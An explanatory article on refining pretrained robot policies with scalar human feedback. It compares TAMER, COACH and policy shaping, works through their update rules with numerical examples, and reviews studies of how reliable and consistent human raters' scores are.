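# Refining Pretrained Robot Policies with Scalar Human Feedback

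## What are scalar human feedback and pretrained robot policies?

A robot policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. A pretrained policy already produces useful behaviour before a particular person starts working with it. Scalar human feedback is a single number that scores the robot's behaviour, which the person can give through a good/bad button press, a rating out of ten, or a mark for success. Refinement uses these scores to change the policy's behaviour without retraining it from scratch.

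A robot arm that pulls out a plug is a convenient example. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, recorded ten demonstrations of the task and trained a network on them for two minutes before it took control of the arm. Twenty times a second the network received the picture from a camera on the arm's wrist, together with the positions of the joints and gripper, and put out a small movement. A person watched with a gamepad in hand. As long as the motion looked acceptable, the software labelled every step as good. When the arm went wrong and the person saw no easy way to rescue it, they pressed a button, and every step from then on counted as bad until they pressed it again. (The gamepad also let the person steer, so the full system, CEILing, mixes two kinds of feedback.)

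### What a score can stand for

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In this setting, the picture and the joint positions are treated as the *state*, although they are only a partial observation of it because a wrist camera misses much of the scene. The movement is the *action*. A *task reward* is a number that the environment or a piece of code computes with no person involved, for example 1 when the plug has left the socket and 0 otherwise.

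Most of the algorithms in this field rest on two further quantities, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define in the standard way. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then carries on with its current policy. Rewards that come later usually count for somewhat less. The state value V(s) is the same total when the policy picks the first action as well. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

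A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the gripper is two centimetres to the left of the plug, and the current policy succeeds from there in 40 of 100 attempts. With a reward of 1 for success and no discount for delay, V is 0.4. A movement to the right that raises the chance of success to 0.7 has an action value of 0.7 and an advantage of +0.3. A movement to the left that cuts the chance to 0.1 has an advantage of −0.3. Neither movement earns an immediate task reward, because the plug is still in the socket.

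When the person presses "good" in response to the movement to the right, that press could stand for a reward, an action value or an advantage, and the choice matters. TAMER, an early algorithm, treats it as something like an action value, while its successor COACH treats it as an advantage. Chisari and colleagues point out that a human judgement differs from an ordinary reward in that the person has already thought ahead and approves of the movement because of where it leads.

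### Scores, corrections, demonstrations and preferences

A press of "bad" doesn't indicate which of the seven dimensions of the arm's action was wrong, or in which direction. Six of them are for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, and one is for opening or closing it. *Corrective feedback* provides this information, because the person takes over the controls or otherwise shows a better action at the point where the policy failed. A *demonstration* supplies the right action for a whole run of states, including many that the policy might have handled well. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) distinguishes the two by what the robot is doing. The robot stays passive during a demonstration, whereas a correction adjusts a motion already under way.

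In *preference feedback*, a person chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour. This choice ranks the two but doesn't show how good either one is, so the preferred one may still be a poor attempt. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that such a choice also carries at most one bit of information, and proposes a slider on which people mark how strongly they prefer one motion to the other. This slider still compares two motions, unlike the sliders described below, which score a single one.

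Scores carry less information than corrections, and they are used mostly because people can give them when they cannot give anything richer. Zhang and colleagues compare the person giving scores to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. Driving a robot by remote control takes skill, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *APPLE*, used live scores for a navigating robot because demonstrations and interventions both require the user to take full control of a moving machine.

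Scalar feedback itself comes in several forms:

- **Buttons.** TAMER accepts −1, 0 or 1, for bad, neutral or good, according to Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*. Many systems use only two values.
- **Ratings.** Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of an arm reaching for a button. Half of them clicked good or bad and half chose a number from 0 to 10. The ratings took hardly longer (just under 30 minutes on average, against 29 minutes 22 seconds) and can express how good a movement was. They are awkward as rewards, though, because the step from 3 to 5 may not mean the same to a rater as the step from 5 to 7.
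- **Continuous sliders.** In *GUIDE* (2024) the trainer hovers a mouse over a window, and its position gives a score at every time step. Ji and Chen describe the range as −1 to 1.
- **End-of-episode marks.** An episode is one complete attempt at the task. Zang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *USER*, had operators enter 1 for success and 0 otherwise while a real arm learned to tighten a bottle cap.

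People can also score a recorded attempt, or answer a different numerical question, such as how far the robot got through its task. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compared these progress estimates with ratings from 0 to 100 and found that the estimates contain information the ratings lack.

The forms of feedback differ in how much behaviour each number covers. A ten-second attempt at twenty actions a second contains 200 actions. If the person gives only one success mark for the whole attempt, the learning algorithm must work out which of those actions deserve the credit. Scoring every half second narrows the search but keeps the person busy throughout the attempt.

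An end-of-episode mark has the same form as a task reward and differs only in where it comes from. Zang and colleagues used both. Code could compute the reward for plugging in a charger at a fixed position from the gripper's position, while a person judged the bottle-cap task. They also tried a *reward model*, a function trained to predict the score a person would give. Theirs learned to tell success from failure using about 1,600 camera frames. On a peg-insertion task, a policy trained with this model did about as well as one trained with live human marks.

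### Where the pretrained policy comes from

The simplest source of a pretrained policy is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that copies demonstrated actions. Small errors take the robot into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. The 2025 survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* points out that pure copying also gives the policy no criterion for doing better than its teacher. In the simulated version of the plug task, Chisari and colleagues got 20% success from ten demonstrations and 74% from a hundred.

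Reinforcement learning in simulation needs no demonstrations and carries no risk of physical damage, but it can need enormous amounts of practice. In a 2019 project described in the same survey, a robot hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube from the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience. Simulators also get friction and contact slightly wrong, and Zang and colleagues note that policies often perform significantly worse on real hardware. Human feedback is a natural way to address this gap.

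In some robots, feedback changes which skill or setting the robot uses but leaves the underlying skills or planner unchanged. The survey describes DexSkills, a system that splits long tasks into primitive skills and learns each one separately. It can then carry out a new task after a single demonstration by putting known skills in a new order. Similarly, a hand-written navigation planner has adjustable settings, such as its top speed, and a learned rule can choose them to suit the surroundings. *APPL* (2021) describes four ways to learn that rule, from demonstrations, interventions, scores or simulated practice.

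*Diffusion policies* generate actions by removing noise. The policy starts with random numbers arranged as a short sequence of actions. A network takes this sequence and the camera images as input and estimates the noise in the sequence. The policy subtracts part of that estimate and repeats the step until the sequence is clean, and the robot then begins to carry it out. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ran ten such rounds in a tenth of a second. Different starting noise can lead to different sensible actions, which is useful when demonstrations vary. If some demonstrators push a block from the left and others from the right, a policy that averages them may do neither, while a diffusion policy commits to one side. *Flow policies* are similar, but their network predicts the direction from noise to action, and they often need fewer steps.

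The largest pretrained policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on robot recordings, so that it outputs actions in response to camera images and a written instruction. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a model from the company Physical Intelligence, about four billion parameters process images and language, and a flow-based "action expert" with 860 million parameters produces the movements. The robot data runs to thousands of hours. *VLAFlow* (2026) used about 5,000 hours, and a single source in *CogACT2* (2026) contributed 946,507 episodes.

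Pretraining changes how much a robot policy can learn from ten demonstrations. The Freiburg network had no pretrained components. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached a new action network to a frozen vision-language model of 552 billion parameters. With ten demonstrations per task, the combined model reached 87.8% on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The tasks differ, so the comparison with the Freiburg network's 20% is loose, but the difference is large.

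Whether such models still need refinement depends on the task. In *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (2025), Xiang, Jin and colleagues judged VLAs not reliable enough for real use without further training. A year later, π0.7 could fold laundry and run an espresso machine with no task-specific training, about as well as specialised models trained with reinforcement learning. Yet *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes adapting a VLA to a particular deployment as difficult. A good general policy is still likely to fall short on tasks that require precise contact. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a real charger, the 552-billion-parameter model inserted the plug in nine trials out of ten, and a model with a two-billion-parameter backbone did so in four.

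### Speed, stability and quality

*Speed* is how much an improvement takes, measured in minutes of a person's time, number of scores, or robot episodes. There is no fixed conversion between these units. The trainers whose data Ji and Chen used produced about two scores a second with a slider, or some 1,200 in ten minutes. Chisari and colleagues' real arm took 41 minutes for 100 attempts at the plug, so scoring each attempt once at the end would have produced about 25 scores in ten minutes. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), about 300 scores were enough for a good policy on a simulated button-pressing task. That is about a quarter of the number from ten minutes with the slider, but each score covered a whole attempt. Without knowing how long the scoring took, it is hard to say which method required more of the person.

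*Stability* means that performance does not collapse during training, and that the outcome does not depend too much on luck or on who did the training. Luck can affect performance even before the robot receives any feedback. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), the starting policy for a simulated delivery task succeeded 90% of the time on average, but its success rate ranged from 52% to 100% depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. A 20-point gain in a single run could therefore be smaller than the difference between two seeds.

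*Quality* is the final success rate and how well the policy fits what the person wanted. Fit is harder to measure, and usually a person has to judge it by watching the robot. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), participants watched videos of finished policies and rated them from 1 to 5 on whether the robot had done what the instruction asked, including its style, and how well it had done it. These ratings were used to evaluate the policies, not to train them.

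Improving one of the three can make another worse. A learning rule that changes the policy a lot after each score needs fewer scores, but a mistaken score also does more damage. New training can also overwrite old. Zang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA to pick up a red toy duck using corrective feedback, with operators taking over the controls when needed. In a day, success rose from 9 out of 20 to 19 out of 20. On the second day they trained it on three other objects. Success with the red duck fell to 6 out of 10 when the system kept only recent data, but was 10 out of 10 when it kept the older data too. Ten trials is a small sample, but measuring only the first day would have shown fast learning and high quality and missed the loss.

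A higher average can also come with a wider spread. On the simulated plug task, going from ten demonstrations to a hundred raised mean success from 20% to 74%, but it also raised the standard deviation from 8 points to 31. Part of that increase arises because results near zero have little room to vary. Even so, a person who trains one robot once cannot count on getting the average.

Success and fit can differ when the person wants something that the success test doesn't measure. *Who Taught the Robot That?* includes scripted users who want the same delivery done differently. One prefers the low gap in a wall, another prefers the high gap, and a third wants the robot to move slowly. A robot can satisfy any one of these users and still deliver the object. A fourth user wants the object left just outside the goal area, so a robot that learns this preference faithfully fails the task.

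## How does a robot turn approval into a change of behaviour?

The learning algorithm receives each button press as a number and a time, without being told which action the person had in mind. The number has a different meaning in each of TAMER, COACH and policy shaping, and researchers have since extended all three methods to neural networks.

None of these methods simply adds up the presses as a reward for the robot to maximise. Under that traditional approach, a robot that collects a point whenever it moves towards the plug can back off and approach again for ever. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports something similar in a simplified Pac-Man, where an agent that received feedback as extra reward shuttled between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026),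 the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods is the recognition that human feedback is not a task reward.

### TAMER: predict the score, then take the best-scoring action

Because trainers think ahead when they judge an action, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat each press as a direct label on recent behaviour. TAMER uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a reward model, H(s, a), to these labels. In the simplest version, H is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), such as the distance to a target. Each press h changes the weights w in proportion to the prediction error, with a step size α:

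error = h − H(s, a)

w ← w + α × error × φ(s, a)

The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without considering later steps. If the person presses nothing, the weights don't change, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied.

TAMER usually needs no random exploration, because the trainer's criticism is enough to make the robot try something else. Each "bad" lowers the predicted feedback for the current action until another action has a higher prediction. This fails if there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

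Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, learning faster than any previously published method. Programs that searched for a policy on their own reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. The later TAMER+RL adds a task reward to address TAMER's tendency to level off early.

### COACH: put the score in place of the advantage

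MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that trainers score the same step differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. They argue that a press therefore resembles an advantage. In the earlier plug example, the movement to the right had an advantage of +0.3. This falls to zero once the policy always moves right, so a trainer who stops praising the movement is giving the right signal.

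Ordinary actor-critic algorithms learn two things, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how good its actions are (the critic). In COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, the person replaces the critic:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and f for the score. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more probable in state s. A positive score moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. If the scores match the advantage on average, the update is a standard policy-gradient step and leads to a local optimum.

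COACH changes the policy itself, whereas TAMER builds a separate model and uses it to choose actions. COACH can therefore start directly from a policy trained on demonstrations. MacGlashan and colleagues suggested this combination but did not test it.

### Policy shaping: treat the score as evidence

In policy shaping, a press is evidence about which action is right. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, assumes that the labels it receives are correct with a fixed probability C. For each action in a given state, it counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones to get a net count Δ(a). If exactly one action is right, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action according to the feedback:

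π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The sign ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results to add up to one. It then multiplies them by π_R(a), the robot's own estimate of the probability that a is the best action, and rescales again. When C is 0.5 the labels have no effect, and when C is close to 1 a single label is nearly decisive.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with a simulated teacher, in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise beat three rival methods in both games. When the teacher labelled half the actions and got 80% of them right, Advise was ahead in Frogger but behind in Pac-Man. The designer has to guess C, and setting it to 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 produced learning curves much like those without feedback.

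*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that later work validated the method with human trainers. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaced the counts with a neural network that can generalise between similar states. In simulation, this version matched or beat the alternatives on average. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses the name "policy shaping" more broadly, for any method that applies advice directly to the policy, including COACH.

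### The delay between action and press

People typically press the feedback button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they want to score. A robot arm that acts twenty times a second has taken 4 to 16 more actions by then.

TAMER spreads the credit for each press over recent actions. Knox and Stone assume that the person had one action in mind and that the delay before the press follows a known probability distribution. Each recent action receives credit equal to the probability that it was the target. The algorithm then updates the model with the credit-weighted average of these actions' features. If all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, twelve of the arm's actions share the credit for each press. In Tetris, with less than one action a second, trainers could score each action separately.

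COACH shifts the press back by a fixed number of steps, d, and applies it to an *eligibility trace*. This is a running sum of past gradients in which older entries gradually fade:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The fading factor λ determines how much credit a press gives to earlier actions. At thirty actions a second, a λ of 0.95 halves an action's share of the credit roughly every half second. A value closer to 1 lets the trainer reward a whole sequence with one press.

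Advise attaches each label to the action just performed, and Griffith and colleagues left delayed feedback to future work. On a fast robot, late feedback would often label the wrong action. The formula can represent this only as a lower C, meaning a less reliable teacher.

### One press on a policy that already has a preference

The three rules differ most when the robot already has a strong preference. Suppose that in some state a policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the person wants it to go right. A *softmax* policy stores a number p(a), called a preference, for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities:

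π(a) = e^p(a) / (sum of e^p(b) over all actions b)

A preference of 1.39 for left and 0 for right gives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Only the gap between the preferences matters.

Let the step size be 0.5. When a press scores an action, the policy gradient for that action's preference is 1 minus the action's probability, and the gradient for the other preference is the negative of the other action's probability. If the robot goes right and receives +1, COACH raises the preference for right by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and lowers the preference for left by the same amount. The gap between the two preferences shrinks from 1.39 to 0.59, and the probability of going right rises from 0.2 to about 0.36.

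More often, the robot goes left and receives −1. COACH then lowers the preference for left by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and raises the preference for right by the same amount. The gap shrinks to 1.19, and the probability of going left falls from 0.8 to about 0.77. With only two actions, "left is bad" and "right is good" are the same advice, but the praise for going right moved the gap four times as far.

A TAMER model that starts from zero contains nothing of the old policy. A single +1 for going right raises that action's predicted score to 0.5 while left stays at 0, so the robot goes right from then on. A single −1 for going left has the same result. The robot also loses the old policy's behaviour in every other state, unless the designer first fits the model to that policy.

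Policy shaping takes the old preference into account. With C at 0.8, one label of either kind gives right a probability of 0.8 according to the feedback. Multiplying this by the policy's 0.2 gives the same product as for left, so the robot now chooses each direction half the time. (This treats the policy's probabilities as estimates of which action is best. A policy that copies demonstrations learns how often people chose each action, which isn't quite the same thing.)

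The weak effect of the −1 under COACH illustrates a point by Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*. They predict that scaling feedback by the policy gradient will dampen it when the policy is already nearly certain, which would make mistakes harder to correct. Their own rule leaves out the scaling and adds the score directly to the preference:

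p(a) ← p(a) + β × f

The table below uses a step size of 0.5 for the first, second and fourth rows. The last column starts from a policy that goes left with probability 0.99.

| Rule | Probability of right after +1 on right | Probability of left after −1 on left | Presses of −1 on left before right becomes the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | 0.36 | 0.77 | just over 100 |
| Direct change of preferences | 0.29 | 0.71 | 10 |
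| Policy shaping, C = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| TAMER, starting from zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Najar and colleagues also expect damping for actions with a probability near zero. COACH's formula mostly avoids this, because the gradient of the logarithm stays large when the robot takes a rare action. But a robot that chooses left with probability 0.99 goes right only once in a hundred tries, so a person who wants it to go right seldom has anything to praise.

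Damping matters a lot for pretrained policies, which often start out confident. A person trying to correct a confident mistake could press "bad" dozens of times and see no change. But damping also protects a confident, correct habit from a mistaken press, while the unseeded TAMER model in the example would drop that habit at once. Najar and colleagues left the experimental comparison with COACH to future work.

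### Two early robots

TAMER and COACH each had an early demonstration on a physical robot. Neither robot began from a pretrained policy.

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. A motion-capture system measured the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. The reward model predicted a score by averaging the scores from similar past situations. Nexi chose its first action at random and repeated it until the trainer first pressed a button.

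The first author was the only trainer and taught five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach and stop close to it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until facing the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
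| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near the front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Nearly all the failed sessions happened because the trainer misread what the robot was doing or sensing. Nexi took time to change its motion after choosing a new action, so a button press could score the wrong action. Knox and colleagues lengthened the actions to 1.5 seconds, or 2.5 for turns, so that the trainer could see each one clearly. The most common problem was that the object left the cameras' range. Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, and the trainer scored the robot for a situation it couldn't perceive. The researchers fixed this with an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object.

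The last four behaviours took much less time to teach than the first. By then the trainer had the alarm, another half day of practice and a better teaching strategy, so the times don't show how much each of these helped. The times also come from an expert who had designed the algorithm.

Four years later, MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose among five movements, based on hand-built features that detected a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. A co-author trained it, using a Nintendo Wii controller to give +1, +4 or −1. The +1 and −1 scores used the λ of 0.95, whereas +4 used 0.9999. At 0.9999, an action's share of the credit takes nearly four minutes to halve, so a +4 could reward all the actions that led to a success. The delay shift was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

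Three of the behaviours involved only the ball. The robot learned to follow it, to approach it when it was far away and back off when it was near, and to hide from it by backing off when it was near and turning away when it was far. The other two needed training in stages. In one, the trainer taught the robot to go to the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder, so that it moved back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave +4 when the robot arrived. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. Each of the five behaviours took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked.

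TAMER, on the same robot, learned the three simple behaviours but failed at both of those trained in stages. It also tended to forget earlier behaviours as it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues trace this to the model treating each press as a target for its prediction. Suppose that many quick presses have raised the predicted score for staying still to 3, and the prediction for moving forward is 2.5. A single +1 for staying still is 2 below the prediction. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying still drops to 2, so the praise for staying still makes the robot drive forward. The researchers reproduced this kind of failure with the real robot. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the action it follows.

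This comparison is qualitative, with no success rates, and the trainer knew how COACH worked. The failure with the lure was expected, since TAMER cannot reward a long history of actions. The forgetting is more serious because it follows from TAMER's update rule and requires only that the trainer's standards change.

However, the TurtleBot study cannot settle Najar and colleagues' concern about damping, because MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant of COACH that changes the action preferences directly rather than through the policy gradient. They chose it for its faster response.

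### From hand-built features to camera images

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that takes images as input. The algorithm trains the network on each recent action separately, with the loss

w × (H(s, a) − h)²

where w is now the probability that the press referred to that action. They assumed delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. To get more from each press, the algorithm stores all the scores in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly, including between presses.

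Nine people each spent 15 minutes training Deep TAMER to play the Atari game Bowling, after a 10-minute practice session. A typical session produced around 1,000 scores. After seven minutes the agents' average score passed the trainers' average, and by the end six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time. Deep TAMER has to compare the predicted scores of all the available actions at every step. Bowling has only four actions, whereas a seven-dimensional arm movement isn't chosen from a short list.

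*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH in a similar way. Deep COACH stores short sequences of up to ten steps, each ending in a press, and trains on them repeatedly. Two of the researchers taught it to walk to a gold block in the video game Minecraft and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred presses, with the game running at a fifth of normal speed to give the trainers time to react.

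Both systems had a pretrained image encoder, the part of the network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers. The encoder gave them useful visual features but no behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that demonstrations could replace this pretraining and supply an initial policy for live feedback to improve, but they didn't test this.

They also ran into the problem that Najar and colleagues later described. The original COACH, which they included for comparison, sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. They suspected the cause was the mapping from high-dimensional images to a handful of actions, so the result is consistent with the damping explanation but isn't a clean test of it.

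Deep COACH addresses this with *entropy regularisation*, an extra term in the update that keeps the action probabilities close to even. It always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are nearly even, a few presses can change what it does. This does little harm to a policy that starts untrained, but it would reduce the confidence a pretrained policy gained from pretraining, and a few mistaken presses could change its behaviour as easily as a few correct ones.

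Replaying old feedback did not fully prevent forgetting. In the patrol task, Deep COACH briefly lapsed into crossing the middle of the room, but almost always recovered after a few more updates. In some Deep TAMER trials, the forgetting was permanent.

### When does COACH converge?

The TurtleBot and Minecraft results show that COACH can work with an expert trainer. A separate question is whether it reaches a good policy when people use scores in different ways. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three kinds of feedback:

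- **Reward feedback:** the score is the immediate task reward for the action.
- **Policy feedback:** the score is 1 if the action matches the one the trainer wants, and 0 otherwise.
- **Advantage feedback:** the score is the advantage of the action under the current policy.

They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback because it doesn't discount later scores. In one of their examples, going left leads to a larger total reward, but going right leads to a smaller one sooner. If the task discounts the future heavily, right is the better choice, but COACH still goes left. Under advantage feedback, they expect COACH to converge, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued.

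Their modified algorithm, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies each update by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps since the episode began. Its eligibility trace doesn't fade within an episode. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, and it performed well under each in a simulated grid world. TAMER did poorly under reward feedback because it uses only the immediate score and relies on the trainer to have thought ahead.

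The proof requires a policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, and a trainer who gives one kind of feedback consistently. It also assumes that every action receives an immediate score. Convergence means reaching a local optimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero although better policies lie nearby). For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues also assume that the algorithm gets close to a policy that is optimal for the 0/1 scores, which their general result does not guarantee.

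Real trainers miss actions, react late and change their standards, so the proof checks the algorithm only under favourable conditions. It also sets no limit on how long learning takes, so a policy can still converge even if it takes a hundred presses before it stops making a confident mistake.

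## How reliable are people's scores, and what do they depend on?

E-COACH's convergence proof assumes that the trainer scores consistently. In experiments, people score the same robot action differently depending on the robot's earlier behaviour, and their standards drift even when that behaviour stays the same. Several methods therefore rely more on the ranking of a person's scores than on their exact values.

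### Scores depend on the robot's record

MacGlashan and colleagues based their case for reading a press as an advantage on an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. Before starting, workers learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog detoured around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker could move a slider towards praise and treats (up to +50) or scolding and a mild electric shock (down to −50).

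The dog followed a script instead of learning. For two episodes it behaved in its assigned style (bad, alright or good), and in the third every dog took the alright route. All workers therefore saw the same first step in the third episode, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed. Workers who had watched a bad dog gave this step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 for an alright dog and −10.8 for a good dog. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

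Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it is a poor explanation for a change from praise to punishment. Still, scores within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, and MacGlashan and colleagues don't give the number of participants.

The result also only partly matches the advantage. When an alright dog takes its usual step, it does no better or worse than its own average, so the advantage is zero. The workers still punished it, perhaps because it had not improved after two rounds of feedback.

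An advantage can change sign as the robot learns. Suppose that in the plug task, moving left leads to success 10% of the time, staying still 40% and moving right 70%. Staying still has an advantage of +0.3 for a robot that nearly always moves left, but −0.3 once the robot nearly always moves right. A trainer can therefore praise a partial improvement at first and punish it later, which MacGlashan and colleagues regard as a useful teaching strategy.

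A pretrained robot already performs many actions well. The person expects these actions and gives them little praise, so most of the feedback concerns mistakes. This suits COACH, where giving no feedback leaves the policy unchanged and faint praise still reinforces the action slightly.

Weak praise is a problem for a learner that reads scores as fixed values. Under TAMER, it made the TurtleBot abandon a good action. A competent robot is more exposed to this failure because it does more routine good work for people to score. A few lukewarm scores for its usual action can be enough to make it switch to one that nobody recommended.

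The problem also arises with training signals that don't come from people. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, any signal that measures behaviour against the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### Supervising a weak robot and a strong one

A robot's record also affects when people correct it. In a study of physical corrections rather than scores, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm. The arm made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and participants could push it towards the right hole whenever they chose. Without correction, the arm's plan would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the other half. Participants believed the robot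 was learning from them, but its plans were scripted.

People supervising the robots failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's attempts that were heading for failure, compared with 2.8% of the strong robot's. They unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of the weak robot's sound attempts and 9.8% of the strong robot's. The researchers had expected the reverse, with people trusting a competent robot and leaving it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

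Another pair of figures in the study casts doubt on this direction. The weak robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so a miss rate of 11.3% means about five failures went uncorrected, alongside at most 16 sound attempts. Failures should then make up about a quarter of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts, and the same arithmetic gives about 1% for the strong robot. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one. The numbers come close to fitting if the labels of the two robots are swapped, and then the original predictions would hold. The study therefore gives better evidence that corrections depend on the robot's record than about which robot is supervised more strictly.

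Missed corrections matter most for systems that treat silence as approval, as the plug-pulling arm's software did. If people overlook one failure in nine, the robot learns from those failures as if they were good examples. Wang and colleagues consider an unnecessary correction less harmful, because it still shows the robot a correct way to do the task. A mistaken "bad" gives the robot no such example.

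### How consistent is one person, and how alike are two?

Yu and colleagues showed 90 online workers 100 clips of a button-pressing arm, each clip twice. The repeats let the researchers check how often a person gave the same clip the same score. Nobody told the workers about the repeats, and three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand didn't notice them. The last column of the table below shows how often two scores would agree if a person clicked at random, with every option equally likely.

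| Type of score | Self-agreement | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

People changed their minds on a quarter of the good/bad labels, even on a task as simple as reaching for a button. Their 0-to-10 scores rarely matched exactly, but they agreed to within two points as often as the binary labels matched. Random scores would agree to within two points less often than random binary labels would match, though raters don't use the whole scale evenly, which would raise the scores' chance agreement.

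Workers' standards also drifted. Between the first 100 clips and the second, 74 of the 90 workers shifted their average score by more than half a point on the 0-to-10 scale or 0.05 on the binary scale. About two thirds of these shifts were upwards. After a correction for multiple tests, the change was significant for 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters. The robot behaved identically both times, so its progress cannot explain the drift.

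Different people disagreed more than that. The average binary rater's pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 58% of the other binary raters, and for scalar raters the figure was 84%. Some of this disagreement comes from how people use a scale, since one person may give a 6 where another would give an 8.

Yu and colleagues then compared the scores with three quantities from a fully trained policy: the action values that TAMER approximates, the advantages that COACH needs, and the ranking of actions that policy shaping uses. Binary and scalar feedback did not differ significantly in how well they correlated with any of the three. This result doesn't support the common view that finer scores are too noisy to use, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally informative.

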